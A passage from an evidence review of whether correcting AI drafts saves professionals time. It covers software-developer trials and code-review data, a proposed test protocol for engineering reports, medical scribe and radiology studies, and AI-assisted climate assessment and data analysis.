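| Original trial, early 2025 (16) | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning for the second trial (10) | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New in the second trial (47) | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the new intervals include zero, so each is compatible with AI making no difference. METR (2026) nevertheless thinks that developers were probably faster with AI by then, and that the trial probably underestimated the speedup because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One said that AI could finish some of these tasks in 2 hours, while doing them alone would take 20.

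For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks. Eight take two hours each by hand, and AI reduces that time by 5%. The other two take five hours each by hand and one hour with AI. All ten take 26 hours without AI and 17.2 with it, a saving of 34%. If the developer submits only the eight short tasks to a trial, it will find a saving of 5%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it can only balance the tasks that are submitted.

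We can't be sure that the missing tasks would have gone better, because the developers in the first trial were wrong about AI on average and might be wrong about these tasks too. But *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) found that developers' expectations had some predictive value. In this reanalysis, the speed-up was 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected to take substantially less time with AI. If they held back the tasks with the highest expectations, the true average should be higher than 6%, but by an unknown amount.

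Another problem was that METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. Others had trouble reporting their time because they worked on something unrelated while an agent was running.

METR's newest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), avoids the refusals by giving every participant AI. In this pilot, published at the end of November, participants each had eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. METR randomly assigned them to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, making it 1.8 times as fast.

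This is a good way to compare two models. Everyone does the same task, so nobody can withhold awkward tasks, and a computer can measure how fast the script runs. But the experiment doesn't include experts working without AI, so a manager can learn from it that one model is worth more than another, but not whether experts are better off with either model than alone. A script is also unusually easy to check, whereas someone would have to read a culvert report to judge its quality.

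### More code, about as many readers

Studies based on company records don't have to persuade anyone to work by hand, and they can cover far more work than a trial. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told the developers to use AI to double their output within a year. Output was measured by the number of pull requests, which are proposed changes to the code that a colleague normally reviews before they are added.

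The company reached its target after ten months. Active developers went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. Output across the company was rising anyway, so not all of this increase was due to AI. After allowing for that, He and colleagues put the gain from AI at about 1.5 times. The gain was 12% when a developer started using the tools, and it grew as they used them more.

That estimate is less secure than one from a randomised trial, because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two methods that compare each new user only with colleagues who hadn't started yet gave gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically clear. He and colleagues argue that these methods attribute too much of the growth to changes over time rather than to AI. They also checked whether developers were just splitting their work into smaller pieces, and found that the typical pull request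 had become larger.

But all this code had to be checked, and the total number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times. The share that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human fell from about 39% to 21%. AI reviewers made up much of the shortfall and reviewed 84% of pull requests by the end.

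The total number of pull requests tripled, and the share that no human reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. Human reviewers therefore looked at more than twice as many pull requests as before, but about nine times as many went without human review. Under the company's target, every unreviewed change counted as a success.

The share of code changes that developers later undid stayed flat, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is some evidence against a sudden drop in code quality, but it can't rule out a gradual one, because developers only undo a change after somebody notices a fault, and fewer people were looking for faults. He and colleagues acknowledge that their measures don't capture faults that cause trouble later or code that is hard to maintain.

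The size of the company's drop in review may also be unusual. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI. Humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests without detectable AI use, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with detectable AI use. The gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, so it probably came from a few people who submit a lot of AI-written code.

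Counting pull requests also doesn't show whether users got anything more. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, tracked more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub through three generations of AI tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similar developer from the same week a year earlier. Developers who had adopted all three generations wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

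So for the same developers, a manager who counts lines of code would report a gain of over 1,600%, while one who counts releases would report 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to the steps that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Extra code is a poor substitute for that work, so making code easier to produce helps less and less. They also found that new apps had become more common in four app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in the first three months after release had not increased. Perhaps many of the extra apps are poor, or perhaps users haven't found them yet, but the data can't separate these explanations.

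Releases are closer to the purpose of the developers' work, though they are also an imperfect measure because one release may contain far more than another. The drainage engineer's equivalent is a report that the road authority accepts and builds from, which is better to count than pages or drafts.

### A protocol for a fair test

The road authority wants to know whether drafts help its engineers with culvert reports. It could run the following test over a few months, designed to avoid the problems above.

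**The list of reports is fixed before drafts are assigned.** Someone other than the engineers lists the next reports in the queue, in order. For each report, the engineer who will write it forecasts how long it would take her with and without a draft. Reports are chosen at random to get a draft only after these forecasts are made. Every report on the list counts in the results, including any that an engineer gives up on. If engineers could drop the worst reports from the unaided group, working without drafts would look quicker than it is.

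If engineers finish one report before starting the next, it is simplest to randomise which reports get an AI draft. Each engineer then works both with and without drafts, so differences between fast and slow engineers largely cancel out. Alternatively, some engineers could use drafts for everything and others for nothing. This stops people from picking their reports, but METR points out that it makes refusals to take part a bigger problem and gives a less precise answer. Assigning whole engineers may still be necessary if the authority wants to learn whether drafts overload its reviewers. A reviewer swamped by assisted reports will be slow with the unaided ones too, so comparing individual reports would not show that harm.

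**Count everybody's time.** The engineer's time, from receiving the task to handing over the report, is only part of the cost. The clock keeps running while a colleague reviews the report, and when somebody has to repair it later. In an invented result, the average minutes per report might look like this:

| | Without a draft | With a draft |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 60 | 35 |
| Reviewing colleague | 15 | 25 |
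| Later repairs | 5 | 15 |
| Total | 80 | 75 |

The engineer could truthfully tell her manager that she saves 42% of her time, but the authority saves only 6%. It might save nothing if the reviewers are senior people whose time costs more. Repairs are easy to miss because they can turn up months later, so the authority should keep the list of reports and check them again after six months.

**When agents run in parallel, it is safer to time the whole batch.** If the engineer starts three drafts at nine o'clock, works on them in turn and finishes all three at half past ten, logging each report from start to finish records four and a half hours for ninety minutes of work. She could log only the minutes she spends on each report, but people are bad at this, and the log would leave out the time she takes to remember where she was. A safer test randomly assigns each half-day to work with or without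 drafts. She gets a similar batch of reports each half-day, works on them in any order, and records when the whole batch is done. This gives fewer units to compare, so the test has to run longer.

**An engineer who didn't write or review any of the finished reports should grade them blind.** All reports should use the same template, with nothing to show which began as model drafts. Before opening each report, the grader decides what needs checking, then records small faults and fundamental errors separately. The authority should also save the model's unedited drafts and include some among the reports being graded. If these do better than the corrected versions, the engineers are making the drafts worse, which a comparison with unaided work would not reveal.

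**A test will probably show an effect on time sooner than one on quality.** Even with 246 tasks, METR's first interval was 37 percentage points wide, and halving the width of an interval generally takes four times as many tasks. Rare faults are even harder to measure. If drafts doubled the share of reports with a fundamental error from 5% to 10%, the authority would need about 430 reports in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the increase, and few road authorities write that many. A smaller test can show whether drafts save a lot of time, but finding no difference in quality would not be evidence that there is none.

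It helps to ask the engineers how fast they felt they worked, and the usefulness form already has a question about time saved. Comparing their answers with the measured times shows how far the authority can trust such estimates later, when nobody is timing the work.

**The test is worth repeating.** The developers whom He and colleagues followed gained far more after nine months than in their first month, and the model will have changed by then too. An undated proposal for software, *We need to get serious about uplift studies*, suggests preparing about 50 tasks every few months and puts the cost of testing each new model at roughly $10,000. Culvert reports would need their own estimate, which would have to include paying for blind grading.

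If the engineers refuse to write any more reports by hand, the authority can offer to pay extra for a short, intensive test. It can also compare two models, or compare a full draft with a bare table of rainfall data, which nobody is likely to refuse. It would then know which kind of help is better, but for the unaided baseline it would have to use old time sheets and reports from before the engineers had a model.

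## Results from medicine: notes, messages and imaging reports

Hospitals have already run parts of the test that the road authority would need. Many clinicians now correct AI drafts of imaging reports, replies to patients and visit notes. Researchers have timed this work, graded the results and asked clinicians for their opinion, though rarely all three for the same drafts. Any time saved was usually small: about half a minute on an X-ray report, less on a visit note, and little or nothing on a message.

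### X-ray reports

A radiologist who reads an X-ray dictates a short report for the doctor who ordered it. In *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting*, Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues (2025) gave radiologists at Northwestern Medicine, a twelve-hospital system, AI-written drafts of these reports during their ordinary work. The model was small by today's standards, but its developers had trained it on the hospitals' own reports. For each examination, it received the new images, an earlier examination for comparison, the reason for the X-ray and the radiologist's name. A draft usually took about three seconds. Radiologists could open it in their normal reporting software and edit it, much as senior radiologists edit trainees' reports.

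Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues compared 11,980 examinations that radiologists reported from a draft with the same number that those radiologists had reported just before they first used the model. The average time fell from 189.2 to 159.8 seconds (15.5%). The saving of 29.4 seconds has a margin of error of 21.5 seconds, so the true saving could be as low as 8 seconds. Saving 29.4 seconds on every examination would total about 98 hours, but the paper gives a total of just over 63 hours, or 19 seconds each. Radiologists who didn't use the model got no faster over the same period, so a general speed-up at the hospitals probably doesn't explain the result.

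Other radiologists then reviewed 800 of the finished reports without knowing which had begun as drafts, and found no difference in clinical accuracy. Radiologists later added a correction to 16 of the reports written without drafts and 17 of those written with them. These checks could miss a small decline, since the reviewers agreed unanimously on only 61% of the reports, and errors are corrected only if somebody notices them. Still, few medical studies have graded the finished work without revealing how it was produced.

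The main weakness is that the drafts weren't assigned at random. Radiologists saw one only if they selected a template, and they may have done so more often for easy images. The two sets of examinations had a similar mix of body parts, but they may still have differed in difficulty.

The radiologists' changes amounted to 31% of the draft's words for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for a typical X-ray of other body parts. Yet there was no evidence that drafts saved less time on the other body parts, which is another reason not to judge drafts by the amount of editing.

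A separate part of the study shows what radiologists had to catch. Software searched the drafts for signs of an unexpected collapsed lung that needed urgent attention. The radiologists' final reports contained 33 such cases among 97,651 examinations, and the software had flagged 24 of them. In eight of the other nine, the radiologist described the collapse as small, suspected or uncertain, while the draft ruled out a significant one. A radiologist who left that sentence alone would have deprived the patient's doctor of a warning. But the software also flagged a large collapse that a preliminary human reading had missed. The emergency department had already sent that patient home and had to call them back six hours later. (The software ran silently, so nobody saw its alert.)

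### How typical the X-ray result is

*Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies published up to May 2026. Only five were prospective or took place in real working conditions, and in 66 the model wrote the report alone. The reviewers judged none of the studies to be at low risk of bias. They couldn't combine the results because no two studies had measured the same outcome in a comparable way.

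Their largest comparison comes from a study in which readers judged chest X-ray reports by a model and by radiologists.

| Share of 8,580 ratings | AI reports | Radiologists' reports |
|---|---|---|
| Reader accepted the report | 70.5% | 73.3% |
| Report missed a finding | 18.5% | 17.8% |
| Report contained a false finding | 11.3% | 9.7% |

Several readers rated the same reports, so the small differences are less certain than 8,580 ratings would suggest. The figure for radiologists is more surprising, because readers rejected more than a quarter of their reports. GDPval's time calculation assumed that the human version is always acceptable, which here would make the AI reports look much worse by comparison than they were. But nobody had corrected the AI reports, so their acceptance rate applies to the drafts a radiologist would start from rather than the final signed reports.

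In another study in the review, experts judged AI reports to be at least as good as clinicians' reports in 77.7% of cases from one collection of chest X-rays but only 56.1% from another. Both the AI's and the clinicians' reports contained clinically significant errors.

The results on time are also mixed. Help from a model cut the time for reading a brain scan from 61 to 53 seconds. But when a model drafted the impression, the short conclusion at the end of a report, radiologists spent 18.3 seconds editing it, against 12.2 seconds in the comparison group, and changed about twelve words instead of six. Radiologists had apparently written the comparison texts, since those needed editing as well. If so, the model's drafts were worse than a colleague's, but the result doesn't show that correcting them took longer than writing an impression from scratch.

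Of the 68 technical studies in the review, 66 raised high concern about how the researchers had handled missing or unusable reports. If the researchers left these reports out of the analysis, the published results would look better than what radiologists would experience with the same models, because radiologists would have to read each unusable draft before discarding it.

### Replies to patients' messages

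Researchers at Dartmouth didn't time anyone in their study of AI replies to patients, but it made news in July 2026 as evidence that correcting such replies can take longer than writing them. Dartmouth's press release, *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients*, attributed this finding to the researchers, though it also left editing time to future work. The headline of Patient Care's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) mentioned a greater editing burden, although the article acknowledged that the results didn't include clinicians' time.

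*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) started with about 146,000 patient messages and the replies to them, from 10,105 patients at one rural health system. The researchers used 144,000 of these conversations to train small models, but tested drafts against only 700 replies. Clinicians had sent 300 of these replies to patients in their normal work. Four nurses wrote another 300 for the study, after being asked what they would include if they had unlimited time. The last 100 answered partly artificial messages. The hospital didn't use AI drafts for live messages, so no clinician in the study edited one before sending it.

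Instead, the researchers estimated how much editing a draft would need. Software split the clinician's reply into sentences and searched the draft for a match to each. A draft sentence counted as a match if the clinician wouldn't have to rewrite it to convey the same meaning. For example, a draft sentence thanking the patient for getting in touch could match a similar one by the clinician. Sentences found only in the clinician's reply counted as additions, and those found only in the draft as deletions. The score calculated from these counts ranged from 0, for no overlap, to 1, for a draft that needed no changes.

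The best score was 0.26, by Gemini 2.5 Pro on the partly artificial messages. Seegmiller and colleagues interpret this as a 26% reduction in editing. The reduction is relative to deleting the whole draft, sentence by sentence, and then writing the reply from scratch. Suppose a nurse wants to send ten sentences. At the rates behind that score, the draft would have about 21 sentences, of which she could keep four. She would delete 17 and write six, which makes 23 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing all ten sentences would take about 31 changes, but writing the reply without a draft would mean writing only ten sentences.

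The draft might still save her time, because deleting a paragraph takes a second and writing a sentence takes much longer. Whether it does depends mainly on how fast she can read 21 sentences and pick out the four good ones, which the score can't measure.

The score also penalises harmless differences between clinicians. When Seegmiller and colleagues treated one clinician's reply as the draft for another's, the score was 0.24, about the same as for the best models. One patient in the study wrote that they felt weak and not quite themselves. One clinician asked where the weakness was and whether the patient had checked their blood pressure, while another asked about vomiting, bowel movements and trigger foods. Both told the patient to make an appointment. Turning either reply into the other would take heavy editing, though neither is obviously wrong.

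### What the message drafts lacked

The small models' drafts contained a lot of medical explanation and few questions. Without special training or guidance, the models explained a symptom, test or diagnosis in 89% of replies and recommended treatment in 82%, compared with 34% and 19% for clinicians. The models asked about symptoms in 2% of replies, compared with 36% for clinicians. In the press release's example, a 32-year-old woman taking a drug for acid reflux had constant nausea. The AI reply was about adjusting her diet, while the physician asked whether she could be pregnant.

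However, most of the clinicians' questions came from the replies written for the study, where the form had a separate box for them. Only about 5% of the replies clinicians had actually sent contained a question about symptoms. So in lacking questions, the drafts differ more from what a nurse would write with unlimited time than from what busy clinicians send. A tool that suggested good questions might therefore improve real replies, even if it saved no time.

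According to Seegmiller and colleagues, three earlier evaluations, including a systematic review, suggest that AI-drafted replies save clinicians only minimal time. This fits the live pilots described earlier, in which clinicians seldom used the drafts and didn't consistently save time. These findings are evidence that the early drafts helped little, which is weaker than the claims in the headlines.

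Clinicians' own views are mixed. Tim Burdick, a family doctor who co-wrote the study, says in the press release that colleagues feel they save about 25% of their time on short messages. He guesses that drafts would bring a substantial benefit only if clinicians had to change less than 30% of the content. These are impressions, and METR's developers were also confident that they had saved time. Nurses in another study that Seegmiller and colleagues cite thought the drafts improved empathy and tone, which a doctor may value even if the drafts save no time.

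### Visit notes: 236,153 drafts and the ones left out

Sanmark, Vartiainen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of an AI Medical Scribe After 236,153 Notes Generated*, analysed how 1,295 clinicians at a large healthcare provider in Sweden used an AI scribe, a note-drafting tool. The typical note took 93 seconds to edit, and this hardly changed as clinicians gained experience.

The 93 seconds depend on a decision about which notes to count. The clinicians had generated 376,596 notes, and Sanmark and colleagues excluded 138,196 because the scribe had recorded no edits to them. When they counted these notes as taking zero seconds, the median dropped to between 20 and 22 seconds. (They also left out 2,247 notes that had apparently stayed open for more than three hours.)

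Neither figure is clearly right, because the researchers don't know what happened to the unedited notes. Some clinicians copied a note into the patient's record unchanged, so zero is the correct editing time for those notes. Others edited the note after moving it to the record system, where the scribe couldn't time the work, and others abandoned the draft and wrote the note themselves. Clinicians estimated that a note took 6.7 minutes before the scribe. If they abandoned one draft in ten and spent that long on each replacement, the rewriting alone would add 40 seconds to the average. The company's system tracks which notes reach the record, but the researchers didn't receive those data.

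The study also measured time only from the first edit to the last, so it included correction but left out most of the checking. A doctor who read a draft carefully for two minutes and found nothing to change would be recorded as spending no time on it.

*For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of 57 studies, describes a simulation in which clinicians needed 4.5 minutes on average to edit a draft note. Clinicians in an experiment may be more careful than usual, and they don't know the patient, so the time needed in daily work could lie anywhere between these results. O'Kane and colleagues found that researchers rarely measure editing effort.

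Sanmark and colleagues also asked clinicians to estimate from memory their total time per note. The average was 4.72 minutes with the scribe and 6.69 minutes without it. Of the 177 who answered, 91.5% wanted to keep the scribe. But the survey went only to people who had used it for at least three months and for over a hundred notes, so it excluded anyone who gave it up early. Some of the authors work for the company that makes the scribe, though the statistician has no ties to it.

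### Unedited notes against human notes

Researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration tested how good these drafts are before anyone corrects them. They recorded five staged primary care visits and gave the recordings to 11 AI scribe tools and 18 clinicians. Thirty raters then scored the notes without knowing the source of each one. According to RT Magazine, the clinicians' notes scored higher for every visit. The Hospitalist reports that the gap was largest for a patient with back pain, where the clinicians' notes scored 43.8 out of 50 and the AI notes 20.3.

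That recording had heavy background noise. According to NEJM Clinician, two of the others contained accented speech, and in one visit the doctor and patient wore masks. All of these conditions occur in real clinics, so the recordings were a fair test of the tools. But they are a less reliable guide to the average note, because the most quoted result comes from one bad recording.

The human notes were also probably better than usual, because the clinicians wrote them for an experiment, with no patients present or waiting. By contrast, *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from real appointments and found that the AI notes scored higher, at 37.1 out of 40 against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. The AI notes were more thorough and better organised, but slightly less accurate. The sample is small, but the result suggests that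 time pressure makes clinicians' notes worse, and so easier for an AI scribe to beat.

Neither comparison shows how good the notes were after correction. The Veterans researchers concluded that clinicians should treat scribe notes as drafts, which is how hospitals are already supposed to use them.

### Trials of scribes in real clinics

Randomised trials give a better idea of whether scribes save time. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), Lukac and colleagues randomly assigned 238 physicians at the University of California, Los Angeles, to use one of two scribes, Nabla or Microsoft's DAX, or to work as usual. In *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Afshar and Baumann gave a third scribe, Abridge, to 66 clinicians in Wisconsin, randomly choosing who started first. A larger, non-randomised study, summarised in Mass General Brigham's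 *AI Scribes Linked to Modest Reductions in Electronic Health Record Use*, compared over 1,800 clinicians who adopted scribes at five US institutions with 6,770 who didn't.

| Study | Scribe | Change in time spent on notes | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lukac and colleagues | Nabla | −9.5% | −17.2% to −1.8% |
| Lukac and colleagues | DAX | −1.7% | −9.4% to +5.9% |
| Afshar and Baumann | Abridge | −20 minutes a day | −26 to −15 minutes |
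| Mass General Brigham | Various | −16 minutes a day (−10%) | Not in the summary |

The Wisconsin figure leaves out the most extreme 0.5% of the data, which contained errors from the conversion to a standard working day. With similar errors removed, the trial found no clear reduction in work outside working hours, and neither did the study of five institutions.

UCLA Health's *UCLA study finds AI scribes may reduce documentation time* reports that physicians using Nabla cut their time per note by 41 seconds. The control group also got 18 seconds faster, so only about 23 seconds of the saving can be credited to the scribe. A doctor who writes twenty notes a day would save less than eight minutes. An error in one of every eighty notes would roughly cancel the saving if each error took half an hour to correct.

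These averages include many visits without a scribe. Physicians in the Nabla group used the scribe for only 29.5% of visits. If the whole saving came from those visits, each drafted note saved about 78 seconds. But the hospital couldn't assume the same saving for every visit, because physicians presumably used the scribe where they expected it to help. In the study of five institutions, clinicians who used a scribe for more than half of their visits saved three times as much documentation time, which could have the same explanation.

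Pooling more studies hasn't settled whether AI reduces documentation time. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a 2026 meta-analysis, estimates a small reduction, but the interval runs from a large reduction to a moderate increase.

The trials provide less evidence on quality. In surveys, the Los Angeles physicians reported that clinically significant inaccuracies, most often omissions or wrong pronouns, occurred "occasionally", and they reported one mild safety event. In Wisconsin, a language model graded nearly 8,000 notes and gave them an average of 4.44 out of 5 for accuracy, but those grades don't compare the notes with unaided ones. Professional coders did compare the two on billing codes, scoring notes written with the scribe 6.87 out of 10 and other notes 5.94. In the radiograph study, clinicians blindly reviewed finished work from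 both groups, but neither trial reported such a review.

AI drafts contain errors worth catching. O'Kane and colleagues found that 1.47% of sentences in AI notes contained invented content, and that 44% of those inventions could have changed a patient's diagnosis or treatment if left uncorrected. At those rates, a forty-sentence note would have about a 23% chance of containing a serious invention, if inventions occurred independently. Newer scribes may do better. Omissions were more common than inventions and are harder to spot.

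### Why clinicians like scribes that save little time

In Wisconsin, 56.1% of clinicians had high work exhaustion without the scribe, compared with 35.4% with it. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that professional fulfilment also rose, but the increase was not statistically significant. In Los Angeles, physicians with either scribe reported a lower workload, even though those with DAX saved no measurable time. The Mass General Brigham researchers doubt that the small time savings can fully explain why clinicians with scribes report less burnout.

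Part of the answer may be that clinicians knew they had the scribe. The Wisconsin trial accepted only people who were willing to use it, and they may have wanted it to work. But a scribe can also make a visit easier without making it shorter. In the simulated visits of *Evaluating the impact of artificial intelligence scribes on clinical documentation*, documentation fell from 36.3% of the visit to 11.2%, yet visits didn't become significantly shorter. The clinicians apparently spent much of the time they gained on the patient. A hospital that measured both time and satisfaction would be less likely to miss this benefit, or to pay for a time saving that might not exist.

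In *Clinician Experiences With Ambient Scribe Technology to Assist With Documentation Burden*, one clinician called the scribe the biggest advance in decades for primary care, but others found that editing sometimes used up the time saved. When asked whether they would recommend it, as many clinicians were critics as enthusiasts.

### Where a draft is worth correcting

Much of the variation can be explained by what information the model had. The X-ray model received most of what a radiologist uses for a plain X-ray. The message models had the patient's words and a summary of the medical record, but sometimes neither contained the deciding fact. For example, a model couldn't work out from medical knowledge whether the woman with nausea was pregnant, so someone had to ask her. A scribe has the conversation, but it misses a swollen knee that the doctor feels and doesn't mention, and it loses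 some of the conversation when the room is noisy.

A model may also need to know who will sign the draft. The X-ray model received the radiologist's name, which presumably helped it imitate that person's usual wording. Clinicians answering messages disagreed most about treatment plans and about what a patient should do if symptoms got worse. Some deliberately left out advice about worsening symptoms because they thought it burdened patients. Seegmiller and colleagues conclude that models have to adapt to individual clinicians. More medical knowledge alone wouldn't solve this problem, because the clinicians don't disagree about medical facts.

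Standard documents leave less room for such differences. Chest X-ray reports tend to follow a pattern, and their drafts needed about half as much rewording as drafts for other body parts. In Sweden, notes of telephone visits took 55% less time to edit than notes of in-person visits, probably because they are shorter and simpler. Ordinary visit notes are less uniform. O'Kane and colleagues cite a comparison in which scribes listening to the same visit agreed on only 35.8% of the statements. A clinician correcting such a note has to decide what belongs in it, as well as whether each sentence is true.

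Drafts also differ in how long they take to check against their source. A radiologist has to look at the X-ray anyway, so checking the draft adds little work. A clinician answering a message may have to search years of medical records. For a visit note, the source is a conversation. The Swedish scribe doesn't store the audio, so the doctor has to compare the draft with their memory, which will be better straight after the visit than at the end of a day with twenty patients.

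None of these studies deliberately varied the context, the type of document or the ease of checking, and they also differed in their models, hospitals and measures. The explanation is therefore more useful for choosing where to try drafts first than for predicting how much time they will save. A clinic could reasonably start with notes of routine telephone visits, which doctors correct as soon as they hang up. When a patient writes that they feel weak and not quite themselves, the clinic might do better to have the model suggest questions for the patient and let the clinician write the reply.

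## Results from law, consulting, science and safety engineering

An error in a visit note or an X-ray report often affects only one sentence. The parts of a legal argument, a scientific assessment or a business recommendation depend more on each other, so one wrong premise can invalidate the conclusions that rest on it. Drafts of such work should therefore be harder to correct. The evidence from these fields is weaker than in medicine, because the legal trials used students and the main study in science had no comparison group.

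### Thirteen climate scientists and one draft

In *AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (Buck, Caesar and colleagues, 2026), 13 climate scientists used an assistant based on Google's Gemini to assess how stable the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC) is. These currents carry warm water north through the Atlantic. The evidence from observations, older natural records and climate models conflicts. The scientists worked in a shared editor, where they could change the text themselves or tell the assistant what to change. They had to weigh the conflicting results and state how confident a reader should be in the conclusions, and no quick experiment could check their judgment.

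The work took five weeks in late 2025.

| Phase | What the assistant and the scientists did | Versions | Logged time | References |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outline | The assistant drafted an outline and eight scientists revised it | 16 | 5 h 17 min | None |
| Sections | The assistant expanded the outline into a draft and groups of scientists revised its six sections | 78 | 33 h 48 min | 26 to 79 |
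| Full report | The assistant merged the sections and four scientists made a final pass | 10 | 7 h 28 min | 79 to 67 |

In total, the scientists logged 46 hours and 33 minutes over 104 versions, and the final report ran to about 7,900 words.

Buck and colleagues counted a draft sentence as retained if the final report expressed the same theme. By this measure, the report retained 123 of the draft's 131 sentences (94%), but 168 of the report's 288 sentences (58%) had no counterpart in the draft.

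The test for retention is generous, because it can count a sentence as retained even when its advice has changed. The draft recommended refining the use of early warning signals, which are statistical signs that a system may be close to a sudden change. The final version advised moving beyond purely statistical signals, because they are prone to false alarms, and monitoring physical indicators such as the flow of fresh water. Buck and colleagues give this as an example of a retained sentence that the scientists elaborated, but someone planning research from the final version would do something quite different from what the draft recommended.

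The two most consequential corrections were also short. The scientists contradicted the draft's claim of a full scientific consensus that the AMOC is weakening. They also lowered, from medium to low, the confidence that humans have caused a weakening. The draft had missed some evidence, including measurements suggesting that the currents have been more stable than scientists used to think. Buck and colleagues observe that the assistant tended to play down such conflicts to give a single account. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* found a similar weakness when two models answered structured questions about research papers on a virus and breast cancer. The models answered much as experts did, but their most persistent problems were judging methods and noticing contradictions.

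Scientists usually told the assistant what to write instead of typing it themselves. The assistant produced about 80% of the revisions, but by Gemini's own estimate, only a quarter of their content came from AI. That estimate is hard to check, but it suggests that the scientists supplied most of the substance and the assistant turned it into sentences.

### How much time the scientists saved

The scientists estimated that a comparable assessment would take 100 to 200 hours without AI. If so, the time they logged means they worked 2.1 to 4.3 times as fast with it. But no other group wrote the same assessment without AI, so the calculated saving depends entirely on their estimate. The developers in METR's study were also experienced, and they believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

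The logged time is also uncertain. It may include some idle minutes, but it leaves out work outside the editor, such as offline proofreading. If each of the 13 scientists did about four hours of such work over the five weeks, the total would reach 100 hours, which would eliminate the saving at the low end of the estimate. Eliminating the saving at the high end would take about twelve hours each.

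The 46.5 logged hours also left little time for reading. The report cited 79 papers at its peak, which works out to about 35 minutes per paper, including all the writing and discussion. The scientists must have known many of the papers already, read them outside the editor or relied on extracts, but only a minority of the scientists had published on the AMOC before. If they saved some of the time by reading less, it isn't clear that this should count as a saving.

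The survey afterwards adds little evidence. All 13 respondents reported working at least two to three times as fast, but four of them put the gain at more than tenfold. At that rate, the work would have taken over 465 hours without AI, far more than the headline estimate of 100 to 200 hours. The scientists and the Google DeepMind staff who worked on the assistant are also among the paper's authors. Eight of the scientists thought the report needed only minor polish, and two thought it needed more work.

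The assistant probably saved some time, because drafting 8,000 words takes a while even for people who know the subject. Any estimate of how much is close to a guess, because Buck and colleagues had no human-only baseline, as they acknowledge. They could get one for part of the work by randomly choosing which sections start from an AI draft.

A comparison group would also show whether the draft narrowed the scientists' thinking. In the outline phase, they kept the theme of 81 of the assistant's 82 sentences. Buck and colleagues point to all the material the scientists added as a sign that the draft didn't limit them. But those additions don't show whether the scientists would have covered other topics if they had started from a blank page.

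### Good plans, faulty code

A data analysis has separate stages, so it is easier to see where a model goes wrong. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent*, Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 the data from a published study of 7,802 eyes with macular degeneration, a disease that damages central vision. In 27 runs, the model had to propose research questions, write and carry out its own plan, or carry out a plan that the researchers supplied. The researchers compared the results with the original study's code and findings.

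The early stages went well. The model proposed 18 research questions. Two graders rated them 4.2 out of 5 on average for clinical importance, but only 3.0 for novelty. The model also chose the right statistical framework in all nine of its plans.

The code then introduced errors that were not in the plans. In seven of the nine runs with the model's own plan, the model analysed 5,794 eyes instead of the 5,978 in the original study. Wu and colleagues traced this to a strict inequality, which excluded any eye exactly on the boundary. Rerunning the analysis would not have exposed the error, because the model repeated it. The error did little harm in this case, because the typical time to reach good vision was almost the same with or without the missing eyes.

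Another error did more damage. In the original study, patients who could read five more letters on an eye chart at the start reached good vision at a 43% higher rate. One of the model's two best plans explicitly excluded the number of injections from this calculation, but the code included it, which changed the 43% to 33%. The same thing happened when the researchers supplied a plan that contained the exclusion and the reason for it. An expert who approved the plan and then trusted the code would have missed the error.

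In one run, a coding error reversed a finding. The model wrote that patients with better sight at the start "paradoxically" kept good vision for a shorter time, and offered a clinical interpretation. The text matched the code's output, so comparing the two would not have revealed the error. An eye specialist might have doubted the finding, but would have had to read the code to see what was wrong. Wu and colleagues rated eight of the 17 written summaries fully satisfactory. Two contained clinically meaningful errors, and seven had smaller problems.

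The original study's human analysis also had flaws. Several variables violated an assumption of its statistical method, and its code didn't account for eyes that belonged to the same patient. The model made the same omissions, so checking its work only against the published code would not have revealed them. When the researchers told the model to test for such problems, it usually did. Wu and colleagues recommend that an expert verify the formulas and who is included in the data before reporting any results. They didn't measure how long this takes, so the study can't show whether an expert who did all the checking would still save time.

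### Law students with and without AI

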